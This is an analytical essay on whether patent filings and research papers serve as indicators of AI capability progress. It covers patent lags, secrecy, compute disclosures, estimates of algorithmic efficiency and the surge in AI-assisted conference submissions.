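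Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021), in *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies*, then applied the method to 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of US patents. The predictions ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a type of network management software. The number of patents in a technology had little relation to its predicted rate of improvement. If the method is sound, a field can accumulate patents quickly while its technology improves slowly.

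The method has not had a comparable test on AI software. The formula was based mostly on physical technologies, such as batteries, solar cells, medical scanners and computer chips. Most of the fastest predicted rates are for software, and the highest is more than three times the fastest rate in the original performance data, so the formula is extrapolating far beyond the cases that support it.

A proper test would need a measure of AI performance whose growth rate could be compared with that of batteries or chips. METR's time horizon is a candidate because its unit is time, but Fithian found that some tenfold increases in the horizon are much easier than others, which makes its growth rate hard to interpret.

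Even if the test succeeded, the method would give only an average rate for a whole technology, so it couldn't identify the leading company or quickly detect a change like the one in September 2024. It also relies on patents to represent how knowledge develops, which is a problem if the leading developers patent very little.

### Reasons to patent or not

Secrecy often protects the methods behind a frontier model better than a patent would. A patent applicant has to explain the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it. If a competitor used a patented training method on its own servers, the owner might never find out. A feature that users can see is easier to copy, but copying is also easier to detect, so a patent is more useful. OpenAI's filings fit this pattern. According to WIPO, they cover product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing, not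 the basic design of its models.

This preference is much older than modern AI. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. In most industries, companies relied more on secrecy and on reaching the market first than on patents.

Companies also file many patents defensively, so that they can countersue or trade licences. Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The Patent Paradox Revisited*, studied US semiconductor companies between 1979 and 1995 and found that the number of patents per dollar of research spending roughly doubled in the decade after 1982. They found that stronger legal protection for patent owners had led large manufacturers to build up portfolios for use in negotiations. A forecaster who treated the increase as a doubling of research productivity would have been wrong.

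#### Subsidies and targets in China

Government policy has a large effect on Chinese patent counts, and China produced about three quarters of the generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025. For years, local governments paid part or all of the cost of filing. *Patent Statistics: A Good Indicator for Innovation in China?* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015) found that these subsidies increased the number of patents by more than 30%. Patent counts still rose with companies' research spending, so they carried some information, but the subsidies encouraged low-quality applications.

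China's patent office ordered an end to subsidies for applications by mid-2021 and planned to phase out those for granted patents by 2025. The government also replaced a target for the total number of invention patents per person with one for "high-value" patents. Yet the number of generative AI patent families from China grew by 64% a year between 2023 and 2025, so application subsidies are unlikely to be the main cause of the latest surge. Other incentives remain. For example, patents help companies qualify as high-tech, which lowers their corporate tax rate.

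#### Eligibility rules in the United States

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, which can include mathematical methods. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court made it harder to patent software that carries out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer. *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), by economists at the US patent office, found that in the technologies most exposed to the ruling, the chance that an examiner's first response would include a rejection on eligibility grounds rose by 31% in the following 18 months. After the office issued new guidance in January 2019, that chance fell by 25% within a year. Both changes came from the rules, not the quality of the inventions.

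Two decisions in 2025 affected AI more directly. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a federal appeals court rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule television programmes and live events, holding that applying established methods to a new kind of data was not enough to qualify for a patent. Many applications for business uses of AI, like those SoftBank has filed in Japan, might not meet this standard.

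*Ex parte Desjardins* concerned Google DeepMind's application to patent a way to train a model on new tasks while preserving its skill at earlier ones. A panel at the patent office had rejected it as an abstract mathematical idea. In September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director reversed that rejection because the method improved how the model itself worked. The office later made the ruling a binding precedent for its examiners and judges, though it doesn't bind the courts. The review panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, so DeepMind did not automatically receive a patent.

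*Desjardins* gives companies more reason to apply for patents on training methods. If US applications for such methods increase in the next few years, some of the increase may come from work that companies would previously have kept secret. The decision came too late in the period to explain much of the difference between 2023 and 2025.

#### Applications written by AI

AI can also increase the number of patent applications by making them cheaper to write. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred applications drafted by AI to those written by people.

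Lower costs make it worthwhile to file patent applications for weaker ideas. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of producing a patent worth $100,000. Its expected value is $5,000, so an application that costs $10,000 would lose money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000, the same application becomes worthwhile. No good estimate exists of how much this has contributed to recent growth in filings. If the effect is large, patent counts could rise with AI capability because better models write more applications, even if the inventions are no better.

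### What patents do show

Patents are more informative about where companies expect to use AI than about how capable their AI is. State Grid published 853 of its 1,144 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, and WIPO connects them with managing the electricity network, predicting equipment faults and planning infrastructure. Bosch, a German industrial company, also entered the top 25. Neither company is known for frontier models, but their filings are evidence that interest in generative AI has spread well beyond software companies.

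Filings can also show a change in a company's plans. Nvidia is best known for its chips, but its recent patents also cover AI software and model designs. It leads in applications for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. IFI CLAIMS counted 128 US applications for agents from Nvidia, 112 from Microsoft and 91 from Google. Worldwide, applications for agents rose by 59% in a year. Some of that increase may come from applicants using a newly popular word for older kinds of automation.

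Patents sometimes grow quickly in the same areas where capability tests show progress. Generative AI patent families for software and code rose nearly fivefold, from 339 in 2023 to 1,616 in 2025, while the total for generative AI rose 2.7-fold. Epoch AI found that capability had accelerated in areas including programming. The patents show that companies saw a market for systems that write code, but they don't measure how well those systems write it.

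A patent filing is weak evidence that a product will follow, especially when a company files for thousands of ideas at once. Filing for the same invention in several countries is stronger evidence, but only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had been published in more than one jurisdiction.

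## Do published papers follow AI capability?

OpenAI and Anthropic patent little but have published influential research, so papers should reveal more than patents about the best models. Forecasters can count papers, weight them by citations, or extract the test results they report. Test results are the best guide to capability and paper counts the worst, but interpreting the results requires details about training that the leading companies now rarely publish.

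### Counts and citations

WIPO's 2024 *Patent Landscape Report* compared institutions by their papers on generative AI up to the end of 2023. OpenAI ranked 325th by number of papers, with 48, even though it had released GPT-4, the most capable model of its time, in March 2023. It ranked 13th by citations, with 11,816, or about 246 per paper.

Companies ranked higher by citations than by number of papers, according to a summary by Sirris, a Belgian technology centre. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most papers, with over 1,100, and Google, with 556, was the only company in the top 20. By citations, Google came first by a wide margin and companies dominated the ranking.

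Citation counts are a better guide than paper counts because one important paper can outweigh hundreds of minor ones. But citations measure how useful a paper is to other researchers, who also cite datasets, software and surveys of earlier work. Researchers who only use a company's model cite its report even if the report reveals almost nothing about how the model works, while a method the company doesn't publish gets no citations.

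Citations are also weakly linked to capability when companies are compared with universities. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities still produced more of the 100 most-cited papers than any other kind of institution. CSET's earlier *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML* found that papers from corporate labs attracted significantly more citations than others, but that papers written only by university authors had made up most of the top 100 in machine learning since 2010. Companies that contributed to the most-cited papers had usually worked with a university.

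Epoch AI tried to correct for these problems by combining several measures. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compares companies by papers, citations, number of authors, largest training runs and contributions to the techniques behind large language models. Google, OpenAI and Meta led on various measures of citation impact and had developed a large share of those techniques. Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies, had less impact by many of the measures.

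The size of training runs and the adoption of techniques are more closely related to capability than the number of papers. A company gets credit for a technique because other developers use it, however few papers it took, but outsiders can credit a company only for techniques they know about. Epoch AI's more recent *Leading AI companies* tracks revenue, funding, staff and computing resources, and includes daily records of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that publish no research can still be compared on most of these measures.

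### Estimating progress from published results

Papers are more useful for measuring algorithmic progress, when a new method achieves the same score as an old one with less computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that by 2019, a newer system could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, with 44 times fewer arithmetic operations in training. That means the number of operations needed halved about every 16 months.

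The test used for AlexNet is now too easy for comparing modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead places 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

They then related each model's capability to its training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, and k sets how much capability rises as compute grows. b is the quality of the training recipe, which includes both the algorithms and the training data. A better recipe has a higher b, so it needs less compute to reach the same capability. "Algorithmic progress" here therefore includes better data.

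The calculation has four steps:

1. Find models of different sizes that a company trained with the same recipe. Differences in their capability should come from compute, so they give an estimate of k. The average was 0.168.
2. Calculate b for other models by subtracting k × ln(F) from their capability.
3. Measure how quickly b rose among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert that rise into a saving in compute: e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

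The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If a model needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations one year, a model trained a year later could match it with about 10²⁴.

The uncertainty is very large. Across the families of models that Ho and colleagues studied, the plausible gain ranged from 1 to 50 times a year, and a gain of 1 would mean no progress at all. They had enough data to estimate k for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each:

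| Family | k | Estimated yearly gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 times |

The gain is sensitive to k because k divides the exponent. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they repeated the calculation with the models that had the best recipes, instead of those with the highest capability, the gain was about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

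An estimate for the whole industry thus depends on how 12 models responded to extra compute, all of them from Meta, which had published the details the calculation needed. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed the same details, researchers could test whether those companies' models scale the same way.

The estimate also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which may not be true. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only on a small model would conclude that it hardly mattered.

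Something similar seems to have happened with real techniques. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) starts from an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments with important innovations, together with results from other papers, explained less than a 100-fold gain. It could account for a 6,930-fold gain only after allowing for scale, and most of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a single 2017 paper, which a count of papers would weight the same as one whose technique saved 1% of compute.

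Published scores can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. In simulations, the method used by Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it detected an acceleration to 1.95 times the earlier pace in about April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. METR's time horizons also suggest a faster pace in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

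### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), gave the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. From these, a reader can estimate training compute with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's figure was 3.14 × 10²³.

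Three years later, outsiders couldn't do the same calculation for GPT-4, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report included many test scores and showed that OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller training runs. But its charts gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which it didn't disclose. Outsiders could see how capable GPT-4 was but had to guess how efficiently OpenAI had trained it.

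Google published freely for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Google DeepMind was still publishing hundreds of papers a year, so its paper count could have stayed high even if it stopped publishing its most valuable methods.

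Anthropic's redactions in November 2026 applied to an outside assessment by METR rather than a paper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

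Anthropic's public and private reports also differed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares a public report from August with a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could also have taken it to mean 1.3.

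#### Detailed reports from China

Several Chinese developers still publish much of what American companies withhold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The approximation uses only the active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

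DeepSeek also reported 2.66 million hours of chip time for this stage of training. Together, the figures imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the figures are believable. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, disclosed enough about its Kimi K2 model in 2025 for the same calculation, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

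DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which also moved share prices in January 2025, explained how to train a reasoning model. OpenAI had released the first such model four months earlier without explaining its training in detail. DeepSeek gave its model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded correct answers. An early version of R1 improved its average score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% during this training. The paper also described methods that had failed, which companies seldom publish.

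These developers give up less by publishing. They release their models' weights, the final values of the parameters, so anyone can already inspect the architecture. A detailed report also helps attract users and researchers, but it still leaves gaps, especially about the training data. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, so the full cost of developing the model was much higher.

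The Chinese reports give forecasters good evidence of what is possible with a known amount of compute, but they can't show whether an American company has found a better method and kept it secret.

### Training runs were smaller than outsiders thought

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

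Ho and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They estimated that better recipes would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed constant, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Recipes would then account for a little more than half of the improvement, but the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths. Kaplan had access to records that Ho and colleagues didn't have.

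Overestimating compute can make algorithmic progress look slower than it is. Suppose that outsiders know how much compute a 2024 model used, but think its 2026 successor used 2 × 10²⁶ operations when it really used 5 × 10²⁵. They have overestimated the second figure by a factor of four, so they will underestimate two years of algorithmic progress by the same factor. If their estimate was sixfold a year, the true rate would be twelvefold:

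6 × √4 = 12

The error disappears if outsiders overestimated both models by the same proportion. Kaplan's statement therefore suggests that published estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low, but it doesn't show by how much. Working that out would require compute figures for individual models over several years.

The statement could also be true even if some training runs were very large. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" of the year's models could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. A model below the 10²⁶ limit can also still be very expensive, since the limit is about 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

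Companies had good reasons to keep their training compute figures secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that disclosure would hurt the company's competitive position but thought the issue was important enough to justify it. Anthropic was arguing that regulators should lower the threshold for classifying a model as large from 10²⁶ training operations to 10²⁵. It expected the change to affect its own models more than most because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

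If algorithms are responsible for most progress, outsiders who rely on papers have a serious problem, because a better training method may leave no evidence until someone publishes it or a more capable model appears. Computing power, by contrast, leaves physical evidence such as chip orders, data centres and electricity use. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. In that case, outsiders could learn little about capability by tracking the size of training runs.

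#### Newly published loss figures

Kaplan's post also included data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own figures in November for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Counting OpenAI's papers could not have revealed this acceleration.

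The loss figures have their own weakness as a measure of capability. They leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
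|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but their capability differed by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but was less capable than o1 or o3. Outsiders also can't use loss to rank the companies, because each company measures it on its own data. They can only compare the shapes of the trends.

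Test scores remain the most useful information that companies publish about a new model, because readers can use them without knowing how the company trained it. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

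### More papers, written with AI

The number of papers has also become harder to interpret because AI makes them easier to write. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that the number of AI papers published each year doubled about every ten years over the past fifty years. Submissions to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose from 12,000 for the 2025 conference to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The 2027 figure exceeded the total for all previous years combined, according to a tally by the AI researcher Denny Zhou that Hiemstra (2026) shared.

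STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where submissions have also risen sharply:

| Conference | 2026 edition | 2027 edition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | about 20,000 | about 60,000 | 200% |
| STOC | about 800 | 1,665 | 108% |
| ITCS (theory) | – | – | 66% |
| SODA (theory) | – | – | 50% |

The 2027 figure for STOC comes from STOC's public list of submissions. The organisers' document gives about 800 submissions for "STOC'25 and STOC'26", which almost certainly means 800 each. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, which is 50% to 100% more and in line with the growth at the other two theory conferences.

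The theory conferences are better evidence of AI's effect than ICLR is, because some of ICLR's growth must come from more people entering AI research, and theoretical computer science has had no comparable boom. STOC's submissions also doubled despite rules designed to limit them. Its call for papers limited each author to five submissions, made every submission public under its authors' names, and required authors to record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. The organisers attribute the pressure on conferences to AI tools, though no one has measured how many of the extra papers AI helped to write.

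Many of these papers may be good. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) observed that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, were becoming more frequent. STOC's organisers expected many more mediocre papers, but also said that AI had made it easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. More submissions can therefore be a sign of greater AI capability, because AI is doing some of the research, but that doesn't mean there are three times as many ideas for improving AI.

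Some submissions contain no real results. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) searched for papers with leftover instructions to replace invented numbers with real measurements, or with blanks where results should be. Shah listed 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 papers on arXiv. One stated that "All values are simulated placeholder results". Shah did not conclude that AI had written the papers or that anyone had meant to deceive. Thirty papers are a tiny fraction of the total, but the search could find only those whose authors had forgotten to remove the evidence. Invented results distort estimates of algorithmic progress more than they distort counts of papers, because a single false score can make a method look far more efficient than it is. Running the tests independently, as Epoch AI does for some benchmarks, reduces this risk.

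Peer review removes some weak papers, but reviewers are under pressure too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. Of those under the ban who answered a later survey, 22.5% admitted using one anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted, so the experiment gives no sign that allowing limited AI help makes reviewing less strict. However, it didn't test how well reviewers detect poor papers written by AI.

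Counting only accepted papers leaves out part of the surge in submissions, because researchers often resubmit rejected papers to other conferences. But the number accepted also depends on how many papers the organisers choose to take. A company's share of the total is no more reliable. If a company publishes 200 papers a year while everyone else's output triples, its share will fall by about two-thirds, even if its own research is speeding up.

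## How far behind the research do patents and papers run?

A preprint can appear within weeks of a result. A patent application normally becomes public 18 months after the first filing. Applications published on that schedule in early December 2026 were first filed in early June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The US patent office takes more than two years on average to reach a final decision on an application.

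### From first filing to publication

US law counts the 18 months from the earliest filing date, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 35, Patents* (2026), a summary of the statute. The other large patent offices use the same period. The earliest filing is often a provisional application, a cheaper US filing that secures a date for the invention. The applicant then has 12 months to file a full application. If the applicant takes all 12 months, the patent office publishes the full application only about six months after it is filed.

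Some US applications stay secret for more than 18 months. USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022) describes the main exception, which lets an applicant ask the office at filing not to publish the application. The applicant must certify that it hasn't filed and won't file for the same invention anywhere that requires publication after 18 months, so an applicant still undecided about filing abroad doesn't qualify. The public then learns of the invention only if the office grants the patent. Applicants who choose this option give up protection in Europe, Japan and China, so companies have less reason to use it for their most valuable inventions. A developer that worries more about disclosure than about foreign competitors might still use it.

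The statute, as reproduced by USPTO, also exempts from publication applications under a government secrecy order and applications that are no longer pending. The second exemption matters more for AI companies, because a company can file, spend a year finding out how useful the invention is, and withdraw the application in time to keep the invention a trade secret. The published record may therefore leave out some inventions because they turned out to be important.

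### From filing to grant

The wait for a patent decision has grown since 2019. The table combines figures from ExecutiveGov's *USPTO Reports Patent Pendency Figures for Fiscal Year 2019* with figures from the *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026), which the patent office's director gave to Congress that March.

| Date | Average months to first response | Average months to final outcome |
|---|---|---|
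| Fiscal year 2019 | 14.7 | 23.8 |
| January 2025 | 20.5 | 26.2 |
| February 2026 | 22.2 | 27.9 |

The final column uses the traditional measure, which USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* defines as the time from filing until the office grants the patent or the applicant abandons the application. It leaves out cases in which the applicant asked for further examination, which usually take longer. It also leaves out any time between a provisional application and the full one. If that gap were 12 months, the average decision would come about 40 months after the first filing.

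US law gives the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) 14 months to send its first response to an application. When the office misses such deadlines, the patent lasts longer, according to USPTO's *Patent Term Adjustment Data*. This extension makes slow examination less harmful to applicants than it might seem, but it doesn't help anyone who uses grants to follow the technology.

Part of the recent increase comes from clearing the queue. The average covers only cases that the office has recently dealt with, so an application that has waited four years raises the figure when it leaves the queue. Squires told Congress that the office had concentrated on its oldest cases and expected the averages to rise temporarily. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, found that the backlog had fallen from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about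 756,000 in August 2026. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. An 11% rise from the January 2025 figure in the table would bring the wait to about 29 months.

Nobody knows how long the wait will be in two years. David Kappos, a former director of the office, told Congress in September that first responses had begun to come faster (*Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, 2026). *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said AI agents could help examiners cut the review to one year. But GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its backlog target before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

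### Preprints and conferences

A paper usually appears on arXiv within a few days of submission. Most of the delay comes earlier, while researchers write up the work and wait for their employer's permission to publish. At Google DeepMind, that wait can last six months for strategically important papers.

Conferences add more time. Authors who submit to NeurIPS in May usually get a decision in September and, if accepted, present the paper in December. METR's paper on time horizons appeared at NeurIPS nine months after the preprint. If a paper is rejected, its authors often submit it to another conference, which takes several more months.

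Citations take longer still, often a year or more, because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and publish it.

### The transformer from first filing to ChatGPT

The transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, has an unusually complete public history. The European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) lists the filings in its patent family. The table adds the original transformer paper and some of the first products and models to use the design.

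| Date | Event | Months after first filing |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files its first provisional application | 0 |
| 12 June 2017 | Google researchers post the preprint | under 1 |
| December 2017 | They present the paper at NeurIPS | 6 |
| 28 June 2018 | Google files the full US application | 13 |
| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT, a language model that uses the design | 17 |
| 29 November 2018 | The application becomes public | 18 |
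| 22 October 2019 | The US patent office grants the patent | 29 |
| 25 October 2019 | Google announces that its search engine uses BERT | 29 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 66 |
| 7 December 2022 | The European Patent Office grants its patent | 66 |

Google applied for a patent on the transformer 20 days before *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) appeared as a preprint. Companies have good reason to file first, because in Europe an inventor's own earlier paper can prevent a patent, while American law allows a one-year grace period. The patent office did not publish the application until 17 months after the preprint.

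By then the application contained little that was new to specialists. OpenAI had released its first GPT model in June 2018, and BERT followed in October. Both used the transformer, which their developers had learned about from sources other than patents.

Neither document made it obvious how important the invention would become. The preprint reported tests on two translation tasks, where the network did better than earlier systems and took much less time to train. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a later patent in the same family, explains that the network trained faster because it could do much of the work in parallel, whereas older networks handled a sequence one step at a time. The patent also lists other possible uses, including speech recognition, summaries, answers to questions and medical diagnosis. Patent applicants routinely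 list as many uses as they can, so the list is little evidence of foresight, even if it looks prophetic in hindsight.

The US granted the patent 16 months after the full application, which was quick. At the average wait as of February 2026, Google would have received it in about October 2020, several months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Canada didn't issue its patent until October 2023, more than six years after the first filing (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, *Patent 3144674 Summary*, 2023).

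Google also kept filing new applications based on the original ones. By early 2024 the patent family included five US patents, granted in 2019, 2020, 2021 (two) and 2024. A researcher who counted US grants by year would record the same 2017 research in four different years.

### How long patents took to reflect the rise of language models

Figures from WIPO show a lag across the whole field. Its *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* sorts generative AI patent families by type of model. For years the largest group was generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method used mostly for images. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, are newer.

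| Type of model | Families published in 2023 | Families published in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 881 | over 14,100 | 16-fold |
| GANs | 2,370 | 5,245 | 2.2-fold |
| Diffusion models | 441 | nearly 4,000 | 9-fold |

In 2023, generative adversarial networks (GANs) had 2.7 times as many new patent families as language models. ChatGPT was already famous and OpenAI had released GPT-4, so anyone who used patent counts to identify the most important kind of generative AI would have wrongly picked GANs. In 2025, language models had about 2.7 times as many new families as GANs.

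The 18 months between filing and publication, which WIPO gives as the reason for the delay, can account for only part of it. Patent families published in 2023 on the normal schedule were first filed between mid-2021 and mid-2022. GPT-3 had demonstrated the abilities of language models in 2020, but applicants were still filing more patents on GANs than on language models a year or two later. Many companies took an interest only after ChatGPT came out, so the full lag includes the time companies take to react as well as the time the patent office takes to publish.

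Patenting of an older method can also keep growing after better methods arrive. Diffusion models had displaced GANs in the best-known image generators by 2022, and WIPO no longer considers GANs to be at the forefront of research. Yet the number of new GAN patent families more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and was still higher than the number for diffusion models. Accumulated totals react even more slowly. The totals for 2014 to 2025 are close, at about 20,900 families for language models and 18,800 for GANs, but two-thirds of the language-model families were published in 2025.

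WIPO suspects that some of the 16-fold growth comes from applicants writing "large language model" where they once wrote "autoregressive model", a broader term for systems that produce a sequence one piece at a time. But WIPO counted only 126 patent families for autoregressive models in 2023, so renaming probably explains at most a small part of the growth.

The same delay affects newer methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but WIPO's *Key takeaways and what comes next* notes that reasoning models and AI agents are only beginning to appear in patent filings.

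### Models that companies have not released

Public measures of capability also lag, because outsiders can usually test a model only after its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card in its technical report, and released it in March 2023. When the public first tried ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI already had a much stronger model. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023.

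More recent gaps have also lasted months. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model in December 2024 and released o3 in April 2025. In July 2025, it reported that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, released in August, was OpenAI's best public model, but the company already had a better one for mathematics.

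These gaps reflect different kinds of delay. The August 2022 version of GPT-4 was unfinished, and OpenAI spent part of the next seven months improving and testing it. A handful of cases with public dates also can't establish a typical gap. The newest evidence is less precise about dates. In the headline of its December 2026 article on Kaplan's post, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 described three generations of extremely powerful internal models at Anthropic.

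A patent's lag depends on whether the comparison is with internal or public capability. Suppose a company applies for a patent on a new training method the day it finishes a model, then releases the model seven months later. The application becomes public 18 months after the company had the capability and 11 months after its customers did. A paper released with the model would lag seven months behind internal capability but would not lag behind public capability.

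### Why the same lag matters more when progress is fast

Imagine an indicator that follows capability perfectly, but L months late. If capability doubles every d months, the indicator understates it by this factor:

true capability / capability shown = 2^(L/d)

The exponent L/d is the number of doublings the indicator has missed. The table gives the factor for several lags at two rates of progress.

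| Lag | Example | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | a quick preprint | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | GPT-4, from training to release | 2 | 3.4 |
| 18 months | a published patent application | 6 | 23 |
| 28 months | an average final decision in the US | 16 | 128 |

With faster progress, AI improves almost four times as much during the unchanged 18-month patent lag. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, 18 months is five doublings, a factor of 32. The advantage of preprints over patents also grows, because AI improves little during a preprint's one-month lag at either speed.

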